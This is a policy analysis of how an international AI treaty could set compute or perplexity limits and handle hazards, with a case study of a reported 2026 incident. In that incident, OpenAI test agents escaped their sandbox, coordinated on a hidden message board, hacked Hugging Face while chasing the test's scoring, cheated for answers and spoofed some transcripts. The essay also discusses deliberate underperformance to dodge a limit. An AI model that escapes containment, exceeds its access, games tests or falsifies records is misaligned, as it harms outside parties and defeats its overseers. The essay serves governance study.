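This rule is harsh because it would cover both a company that miscounted its FLOP and one running a secret superintelligence project. The response to each could still differ, since enforcement would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and might escalate to disrupting the project. A dispute process is meant to limit unnecessary action.

The halt in this agreement covers everyone and begins when the agreement enters into force, without requiring a finding of a violation. Findings are used to deal with those who cheat. This design is strong for keeping a halt in place, but it does not help governments that want to continue AI development for now and stop later.

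### Why limit compute instead of capability?

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do. They chose to limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and once a dangerous model exists it may be impossible to contain. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, so it is less likely to cross the limit by accident. Outsiders can also check the figure by monitoring the chips.

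By a common rule of thumb, training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A company that trained a 20-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens would therefore use about 9.6 × 10²³ operations, just under the limit. With 9 trillion tokens, the run would take about 1.08 × 10²⁴ operations and be illegal. The company can calculate this before it rents any chips, but it has no comparable way to work out whether the model will be able to automate AI research.

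Numerical limits have precedents in arms control. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union capped their underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues argue that such caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words. Countries can still dispute the measurements, however. In the 1980s the United States alleged that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the cap, while seismologists disagreed about how to convert their readings into kilotons.

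A compute limit also weakens as training methods improve. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a legal run of just under 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would have needed about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the recent trend is much faster.

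This is why the agreement bans some research as well as large training runs. Its drafters dislike this but see no alternative, because progress would otherwise continue through better algorithms. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments would interview these people and encourage whistleblowers. The clear limit on compute therefore depends on a much less clear limit on what people may study. Inspectors can count chips, but they may have no physical evidence that a researcher has developed a better training method.

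Where to set the limit is a separate problem. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, often far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. These models included some that advanced the frontier. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ FLOP, so a halt that used the same threshold might miss some of the most capable systems in the world. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be much more likely to catch them, but it would also catch many models that are nowhere near the frontier.

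Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute admits it is betting that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough with the methods available when the agreement begins. A compute limit can therefore make it very clear whether a party broke the rule but leave it largely unclear whether the model is dangerous.

### Could a measure of capability be the rule?

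OpenAI has proposed a limit that depends more directly on ability. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

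Their suggested metric is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data, so developers should track how well their models predict.

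Suppose a text continues with three tokens, and a model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, so the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

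Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's internal code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). That is a perplexity of about 2.7.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a legal threshold because it reflects improvements in algorithms and data. It is also easier to predict than performance on tests of specific abilities. Companies already use small training experiments to predict the loss of a much larger model, so a developer would often know before a big run whether the model would cross the threshold.

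But somebody still has to decide which loss is dangerous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers loss meaningless until researchers tie it to what models can do in the real world. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that when OpenAI published its figures, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

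Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to OpenAI on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

First, loss measures only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which developers reward the model for tasks such as solving problems and writing code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures from Anthropic's internal index of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

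Kaplan works for Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, and the index is also Anthropic's. But Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion from OpenAI's figures. They show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from other sources. Pretraining has improved sharply since GPT-5.3, so loss may be a better guide to the newest models than it was to those of 2024 and 2025.

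Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could game the measure. A company could adjust its training, at almost no cost, to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Even without cheating, the way a model divides text into tokens affects the score. If another model split the three-token text above into six tokens but gave the whole text the same probability of 1/64, its perplexity would be 2 instead of 4, even though it would be no better at predicting the text. Measuring loss per character would fix the token problem, but companies, which usually want to look good on AI tests, would still have a reason to do badly on purpose under a legal limit.

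The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will behave in ways their developers did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that companies might also use the time below the limit to find better ways to train models.

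Kaplan wants developers to track loss alongside a model's general ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These additions are much closer to what people worry about. But a developer can measure them properly only once the model exists, so adding them brings back the problem that led Scher and colleagues to choose compute.

Pachocki's plan does not yet set a limit that anyone could violate. Kaplan describes it as one in which laboratories would each commit to common limits. Constantin points out that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. OpenAI argues that shared rules are needed to keep cautious laboratories from falling behind, and says that its own pause in training its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost".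 A treaty could make such a limit an obligation, but its drafters would first have to agree on a test text that no developer had seen and a way to catch deliberate underperformance.

### The rule has to come first

When diplomats negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, they already knew which materials went into a bomb. People drafting an AI treaty can't yet list every dangerous ability, and any they leave out will be lawful, as Iran's declared enrichment was.

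One reply is to write a broad rule. Scher and colleagues' agreement bars states from permitting activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, which could cover many that nobody had thought to list. But broad rules are harder to enforce. The IAEA's board has disagreed for decades about what non-compliance means, even though nuclear technology is much better understood than AI.

Another option is to change the rule quickly. The agency's head would have much the same 30-day emergency power as in the draft treaty that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, except that the United States and China could each veto an extension. This is fast for international law, but the change cannot apply retroactively. A company that finished its training run the day before the change would have broken no rule and would still have the model.

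### A developer can cross the line without knowing

A company may train a model to write better software and discover weeks later that it is also very good at finding ways into other people's computers. Engineers, by contrast, don't enrich uranium to 60% by accident, because they have to run centrifuges for that purpose.

Punishing a company for discovering that its model has a forbidden ability is unfair, and it could also make everyone less safe. If the discovery makes the company a violator, it has a reason not to look, when it might otherwise have run careful tests and reported the results.

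A treaty can avoid much of this by regulating what developers do instead of what their models turn out to be capable of. Amodei includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators among the principles of his proposed legislation. A company knows whether it has skipped a required test or kept an evaluator out of a meeting. The IAEA has had some success with findings of this type, and the 2025 finding against Iran was for failing to cooperate. But a company can follow every procedure and still produce a dangerous model, and then there is no violation to act on.

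### AI has no significant quantity

The IAEA's significant quantity for a nuclear material, such as 8 kg for plutonium, is based on physics, is the same for every country, and has hardly changed in decades. AI has no agreed equivalent. The 10²⁴ FLOP limit is a cautious guess, and improvements in training methods would make it outdated within a few years.

But inspectors use the significant quantity only for planning, and an AI agency could set a similar goal without knowing exactly which models are dangerous. It could ask how many chips somebody would have to hide to complete a banned run before anyone noticed.

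If 16 H100s need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, about 390 could do it in a month. By this rough estimate, inspectors who wanted a month's warning would need to be able to notice 390 missing chips. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, about 130 chips would be enough to produce an equally capable model after one year, and about 43 after two. Unless the ban on research held, the number of missing chips that inspectors needed to detect would keep falling, unlike the fixed 8 kg threshold for plutonium.

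### Stopping one party leaves its rivals running

The IAEA could find Iran in non-compliance without worrying that another country was about to finish the same programme. AI developers are much closer to one another in progress. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Even a joint American and Chinese halt, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably hold for only a couple of years before someone else caught up. A finding against a single company would gain less time than either, because its domestic competitors could also continue.

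Scher and colleagues solve this problem with a limit that binds everyone from the start, so a finding stops the one party that cheated when the others have already stopped. But governments must first accept the general halt for reasons unrelated to any violation. If they are not ready to do that, a finding against the leader mostly lets another party take the lead.

### Cases take years

The second Iran case took about eight years from the start of the investigation to the report to the Security Council. A cluster of 1,600 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week. An agency that worked at the IAEA's speed would still be deciding whether a run was illegal long after people had copied, used and replaced the resulting model.

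Clearer rules would speed up a finding somewhat, because inspectors can check whether a cluster was registered much faster than they can trace the origin of old uranium particles. But much of the delay over Iran was political, and governments would be tempted to delay in the same way if the suspected violator were a powerful country with an important AI industry.

Requiring permission in advance is a better answer. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, a monitored run cannot start until both the American and the Chinese inspector have signed, and the agency can refuse a run if it does not get enough access to the data. Nobody has to prove a breach to stop the run. This resembles the IAEA's unable-to-verify finding, except that the consequence is automatic, and a developer gains nothing by keeping inspectors out. Investigators would need to build a case only against runs that somebody had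 tried to hide.

The drawback is that the United States and China could each block the medium-sized training runs of any other country in the agreement, including each other's. An inspector might refuse to sign because a model was dangerous or because it came from a competitor, and the developer would have trouble telling which.

### Chips can be counted

The best reply for the nuclear model is that inspectors do not need to measure capability if they can track the hardware. Frontier training takes thousands of specialized chips, and a small number of companies make them. Each chip can have a serial number and an entry in a register, much as a nuclear facility accounts for its plutonium. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100s, and could find the large ones within days or weeks.

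Smaller sites are harder to find. The same researchers are unsure whether anyone could reliably find 1,000 chips, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could complete a banned run in about 12 days. The IAEA has long had a similar problem with undeclared nuclear material. Tracking new chips from the factory would help, but a great many are already in circulation.

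Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing, because the same hardware can train a new model or run an old one for customers, and a register does not show which. Scher and colleagues would rely at first on inspectors with continuous physical access to the chips. Secure monitoring built into the chips could eventually replace much of that, but they think it might take two to five years to develop. Companies, and the armed forces that use the same chips, would dislike having foreign inspectors in their data centres for that long.

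Counting chips does little about models that already exist. A company that trained a dangerous model before the limit took effect could run it on hardware that inspectors had approved. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments would then have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which would be more invasive. This is one of their main reasons for wanting to halt AI development early.

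They also accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. A chip register would be a reasonable first step, because the United States and China could begin one without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is or deciding whether a later halt should begin with a declaration or a finding.

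## How would each model have treated the 2026 OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within four months, OpenAI had declared another of its models dangerous, and California had sued OpenAI over the break-in. OpenAI's announcement resembled a hazard declaration, while California was trying to establish a violation.

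### The break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, and it had deliberately turned off safeguards that its public products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, set up a shared message board and attacked Hugging Face while looking for help with the test. Hugging Face stopped the attack itself and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests on July 20 and the next day publicly called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026).

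OpenAI then let two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, work on its premises for six days. They looked mostly at July 7 to July 13, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces part of METR's account. METR published its findings on August 26. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on the board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

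OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) helps explain this motive. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating. But some had read the test's published materials, which described a check on how each answer was found, and they kept attacking Hugging Face to get past that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

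### OpenAI declares a hazard

On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety policy. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI could not yet confirm that the model was Critical, but it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

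Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) repeated that Astra models "may have a critical level of cyber capability" and said that many workloads were still paused. OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was holding back its largest planned run.

OpenAI had in effect declared a hazard in its own product. It described a danger without admitting that it had broken a rule, and it acted before it was certain. Its policy had committed it to pause at this threshold, as Fortune (2026) reported, so a kind of halt trigger already existed. But OpenAI itself had written the condition, judged whether Astra met it and chosen what to stop. The White House learned of the delay to Astra's release because OpenAI volunteered the information, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release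 of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). No rival had to stop, and in February Anthropic had weakened its own commitment to pause.

The effect of this declaration is hard to separate from that of the break-in. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, but later described the two-week pause as a response to weaknesses in its training infrastructure after the incident.

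OpenAI also decided when to resume. Paused work could restart once it met new requirements for security, monitoring and evidence of safe behaviour. The company restarted the large run on August 28, three weeks after its first announcement, although some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1. OpenAI confirmed that day, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra was Critical. The pause on the large run ended because OpenAI considered its safeguards good enough, even though it was now more confident that the model was dangerous. A WHO emergency, by contrast, ends when the event itself no longer meets the criteria.

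### California alleges a violation

State governments took the other approach. In August a coalition of attorneys general said that OpenAI's inability or unwillingness to make its products safe posed an imminent risk to their states, according to the Iowa Attorney General. Alabama issued a subpoena on August 24 (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued on November 16.

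Bonta makes two claims, summarised in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The first is that OpenAI misled users and the public about its testing, breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that its unsafe testing created a *public nuisance*, a legal term for a serious interference with rights that everyone shares. California wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up the profits from those practices, and fine it $2,500 per violation.

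To win the first claim, the state must show that OpenAI's practices were unlawful or unfair, or that its statements were likely to mislead people. It does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. The nuisance claim may be harder to win, because the state must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with public rights, and the most direct victim was a single company. Neither claim requires a court to decide whether a model crossed a capability threshold.

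California mainly argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

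OpenAI has conceded some of this. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, and the company accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". But OpenAI says this with hindsight, and California will have to show the danger was clear enough at the time.

California and OpenAI also differ on how the company found out about the attack. California says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control. According to OpenAI's published timeline, its monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the company then notified Hugging Face. On either account, OpenAI did not notice the attack until days after Hugging Face had contained it.

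OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Pusateri is right that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. In early August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system after a contractor set up a test incorrectly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). These incidents support a halt that applies to every developer, which a declared hazard could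 have produced, but they do not answer the charge that OpenAI misled the public.

### When could an international body have declared a hazard?

No international body could have declared an AI hazard or found a violation in July 2026, so any account of what one would have done is hypothetical. A single event also cannot show which model is better, and this one was unusually easy to investigate because the victim detected the attack and the developer admitted responsibility within days.

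Suppose an AI agency had the WHO's powers to gather reports and declare an emergency, and a treaty obliged states to halt specified work after a declaration. The agency might first have heard of the attack from Hugging Face on July 16. Like the WHO, it could then have asked governments to verify the report. Hugging Face had described an attack by an autonomous AI agent that took more than 17,000 actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agency could have declared an emergency without knowing whose agent it was, just as the WHO can before anyone has found the source of an outbreak. But until the developer was identified, it could hardly have judged how capable the model was or whether others like it existed.

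OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 provided much of that evidence. On the WHO's timetable, the United States would have had 24 hours to verify the report. If it had then objected to a declaration, the agency would have called in its expert committee after another 48 hours. A determined director could have declared a hazard by about July 24 or 25, though a more cautious one would probably have waited for the August 26 reports.

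The agency would then have had to describe the hazard, and a capability threshold would have been a poor way to do so. OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face had never received that label. OpenAI described the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High, one level below Critical. A halt trigger set at OpenAI's Critical threshold would not have covered the research model, but would have stopped Astra about four weeks later.

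Astra may also have been better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. In an OpenAI test based on the break-in, Sol tried to reach forbidden systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. Models can recognise tests, so this is limited reassurance. OpenAI also found that running models with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure. The danger in July seems to have come from hacking ability, a habit of cheating learned in training, and missing safeguards together, and a threshold for hacking ability covers only the first of these.

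The agency's description of the hazard would have determined who had to stop. If it had described the hazard as any model that could hack as well as the one in the attack, the halt would have applied to other developers as well as OpenAI almost at once, because OpenAI expected many other models, including open ones, to catch up soon. Governments would have resisted stopping so much work over an attack that had already ended.

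A narrower declaration could have covered the testing of hacking ability with safeguards turned off. Every developer would have had to stop such tests until somebody had checked that the agents could not get out. OpenAI did something similar straight after the incident, pausing work in its research clusters that let advanced models run code or use tools with internet access. This halt would have been less disruptive and much easier to justify. But developers also use tests to discover that a model is dangerous, and a long ban might have delayed the finding about Astra. The agency would have had to let tests resume quickly wherever the isolation was good enough.

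### What would a finding have required?

An international agency could not have found a violation, because no known treaty obliged OpenAI or the United States to keep AI agents contained. It could only have condemned the break-in, as with India's nuclear tests in 1998.

Some obligations did exist inside the United States. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. But according to KQED, OpenAI did not have to report the break-in, because the harm was not severe enough and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI had also signed a binding agreement with California in 2025 that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates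 OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that law generally requires intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have directed the agents to attack Hugging Face.

If a treaty had contained a suitable rule, the time needed to find a violation would have depended on the rule's wording. Under a strict rule that no model in testing may enter an outside system, OpenAI's admission on July 21 would have been nearly enough to establish a violation, but the rule would also have given OpenAI a reason not to admit the break-in. A rule requiring reasonable safeguards would have taken much longer to apply. California filed its suit 118 days after the disclosure and still has to prove its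 case.

A third possibility is a rule that developers must monitor every test of this kind. OpenAI acknowledged in its August 26 report that the monitors it used on many other training runs had not been running on these tests, so proof of a violation would have come about five weeks after the disclosure. It also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident, so an older version might have done worse. Still, a company that obeyed this rule would have had a good chance of preventing the attack, and inspectors could have checked compliance fairly easily. This is the best argument the event offers for the IAEA's approach.

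Inspectors would have found other questions harder to answer. OpenAI had deactivated the main model and restricted access to it, so METR could not test it. Seven percent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, which makes the agents' own records less reliable as evidence. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with mostly public information and redacted documents. An international agency that received similar answers might have reached only an unable-to-verify finding by the autumn.

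Even with good evidence, a board of governments might have been lenient because the formal violator would probably have been the United States. The IAEA's board was lenient with South Korea in 2004 over its scientists' secret experiments, and the United States would have had a similar excuse and far more influence.

### The dates side by side

The last two columns of this timeline are a reconstruction that assumes an agency with powers like the WHO's and a treaty with rules on containing and monitoring AI agents.

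| Date in 2026 | What happened | Hazard declaration | Finding of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet | Grounds for a report, probably too little for a declaration | Possibly a breach, but nobody outside OpenAI knew |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The agency could start asking governments | No suspect |
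| July 21 | OpenAI admitted responsibility | A declaration possible by July 24 or 25 | Nearly enough proof for a strict containment rule |
| August 7 | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Clear grounds under a capability threshold | None: the ability broke no rule |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR published their reports | Better evidence for narrowing or extending a halt | Enough proof for a monitoring rule |
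| August 28 | OpenAI restarted its large training run | A halt might still apply, unless the agency accepted the safeguards | No effect without an order to stop |
| November 16 | California sued | The agency would have reviewed the halt by now, on the WHO's three-month cycle | Only an accusation, under a rule about reasonable safeguards |

A declaration would probably have come about four months before even an accusation under a rule about reasonable safeguards. A strict rule would have removed most of that difference. But neither a declaration nor a finding in late July would have stopped the attack, which had ended by mid-July.

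OpenAI's best opportunity to prevent the break-in came about six weeks earlier, when its team first saw agents communicating and reaching the internet. A duty to report such signs within 24 hours, like the one the WHO places on governments, might have brought in outsiders before the agents reached Hugging Face. But that would have depended on somebody at OpenAI recognising what the signs meant. When agents overloaded an internal service in early July, the leaders handling the problem did not know about the message board. They had the service rebuilt, and the tests resumed.

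## What changes when those under assessment create, report and judge the hazard?

In 2026 OpenAI built the agents that attacked Hugging Face, published its own account of the attack, and decided when its paused work could resume. Governments report their own outbreaks to the WHO and their own nuclear material to the IAEA, but someone else judges those reports. An AI treaty would have to decide how much of the reporting and judging to take away from developers and their governments.

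### Creating a danger lawfully

International law has rules for states that create dangers without doing anything wrong. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. They cover activities that international law does not prohibit but whose physical consequences could cause significant harm in another country. The risk may be a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disastrous harm, which is how many researchers would describe the risk from advanced AI.

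Suppose a company wants to build a chemical plant on a river that flows into the next country. Its government must have someone assess the risk before deciding whether to authorize the plant. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm across the border, the government must notify its neighbour, share the technical information, and wait up to six months for a reply before deciding. The two governments then consult on how to prevent the harm. If they cannot agree, the first government may still approve the plant, but it must take its neighbour's interests into account.

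A neighbouring government that hears of a risky project without receiving a notice can ask for consultations. While these continue, it can ask the other government to suspend the activity for a reasonable period "where appropriate". This is the closest the articles come to a halt trigger, and nobody has to prove a violation to use it. But a reluctant government could easily refuse by claiming that a suspension is not appropriate.

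The main duty is *due diligence*, which requires a government to take all appropriate measures to prevent harm but not to guarantee that none will occur. A careful government may therefore have breached nothing even if its plant explodes, while failing to notify a neighbour may be a breach even if the plant runs perfectly. In a similar case in 2010, the International Court of Justice considered pulp mills that Uruguay had authorized on a river it shares with Argentina without first giving the notice that a treaty between them required. The court found that Uruguay had breached its duty to notify but not its duty to prevent pollution, and it let the one completed mill keep operating.

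A government could treat a large training run in the same way, as a lawful activity that requires an assessment and a warning to others. The articles would be a weak basis for this, because the UN General Assembly has commended them to governments but states have never turned them into a treaty. The court in the Uruguayan case did, however, treat the assessment of serious cross-border environmental risks as a general legal duty. It is also unclear whether AI harms count as "physical consequences". Damage from a model that disabled a foreign power grid might qualify, but if a user had asked the model to do it, the developer's government could blame the user.

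The procedure also assumes a small number of neighbours. A dangerous AI model could harm people in any country, and a government could hardly consult every other country for six months before each training run. An agency could receive the notices for all of them. But the articles let a government withhold information vital to national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, as long as it cooperates in good faith to provide as much as it can. For a frontier model, that exception might cover most of what other governments wanted to know.

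### What Chernobyl changed

The closest precedent for a government reporting a danger it created came out of the Soviet government's failure to warn other countries about Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded early on April 26, 1986. On the morning of April 28, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish power station more than 1,000 km away. Swedish officials worked out that the source was probably in the Soviet Union and asked the Soviet government, which announced the accident that evening.

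Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when an accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material may cross a border in amounts that matter for safety. The government concerned must "forthwith" tell the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where. It must then provide details that help them protect people, such as the size of the release and the weather conditions. A government does not concede fault by giving notice, and the convention sets no penalty for failing to give it.

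A government can still stay silent. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and scientists who studied the measurements concluded that it most likely came from the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia. Russia denied this, and no government reported an accident. The amounts in Europe were too small to harm anyone, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to give notice even if Mayak was the source.

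In both cases the wind carried the evidence abroad. An unreleased AI model spreads no such evidence, so a convention modelled on the nuclear one would depend much more on the honesty of whoever had the model. It would also have to apply earlier, to alarming test results as well as accidents. The nuclear convention does not require notice of accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report these voluntarily. Governments would probably want a similar exception for military AI.

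### Why honest reporting is expensive

The first cases of SARS appeared in Guangdong, China, in November 2002. China did not report the outbreak to the WHO until February 2003, after rumours had spread abroad. In April a military doctor, Jiang Yanyong, revealed that hospitals in Beijing had far more SARS patients than officials admitted. The government then raised its count for the city about ninefold and removed the health minister and the mayor.

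Canada's experience suggests why a government might hide an outbreak. Canada reported its SARS cases openly, and in April 2003 the WHO advised people to postpone unnecessary travel to Toronto. The WHO withdrew the advice within a week, after Canada protested, but tourism in the city suffered badly that year. In November 2021, South African scientists quickly announced a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, and within days dozens of countries banned travellers from southern Africa. The South African government complained that the world was punishing it for being good at detecting variants. Nobody had accused either country of breaking a rule, so removing blame does not by itself protect those who report a hazard from harm.

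The current WHO rules give governments some confidentiality to offset these costs. Aviation has gone further. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's crew had no way of learning about it.

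The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which could not punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still find that a violation occurred. Aviation workers have filed well over a million reports, which is good evidence that people will admit mistakes when it is safe.

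AI developers would find it harder than pilots do to report safely. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so rivals could probably guess which one had filed a report. A developer that reported a dangerous capability might also have to stop its most valuable work, even if nobody blamed it, whereas a pilot's report doesn't ground the pilot's airline.

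Governments are still deciding what developers should have to report. In a 2026 letter to Britain's AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked what reporting requirements existed for incidents like OpenAI's and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

### A toy model of reporting

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the consequences of a report affect the incentive to make one. Only the relative sizes of the numbers matter.

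Suppose a developer discovers that its model has crossed a capability threshold. Halting work costs the developer 10, losing ground to rivals that don't halt costs it 20 more, and a sanction costs another 10. If the developer conceals the result, inspectors have a 0.3 probability of finding out. If they do, the developer bears the same costs as if it had reported the result, plus a penalty *p* for hiding it.

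If reporting leads to all three costs, honesty costs 10 + 20 + 10 = 40, while concealment costs 0.3 × (40 + *p*) on average, or 12 + 0.3*p*. Honesty therefore costs less only if the penalty *p* is more than about 93, over nine times the cost of the halt. If a report instead leads to a no-fault halt for everyone, honesty costs 10 and concealment costs 3 + 0.3*p* on average, so honesty costs less if *p* is more than about 23.

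| What follows a report | Cost of reporting | Penalty needed if detection is 0.3 | Penalty needed if detection is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer halts alone and is sanctioned | 40 | About 93 | 10 |
| Everyone halts and nobody is blamed | 10 | About 23 | 2.5 |

More generally, if reporting leads to a loss of *C* and the probability of detection is *q*, the penalty for concealment has to exceed *C*(1 − *q*)/*q*. Removing blame cuts the necessary penalty to a quarter in this example, but better detection can reduce it further. Raising the probability of detection from 0.3 to 0.8 cuts the penalty from 93 to 10 even if reporters still face sanctions. If inspectors kept punishing reporters, they would have to catch about 63% of concealment to need no larger a penalty than a no-fault rule needs with 30% detection.

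A penalty of 93 might be impossible to collect, because a company can go bankrupt and a powerful government can refuse to pay. A penalty of 23 is more realistic. If an agency sanctioned a concealer and also kept it halted after its rivals had resumed, the concealer would lose 30 in total, which is more than enough.

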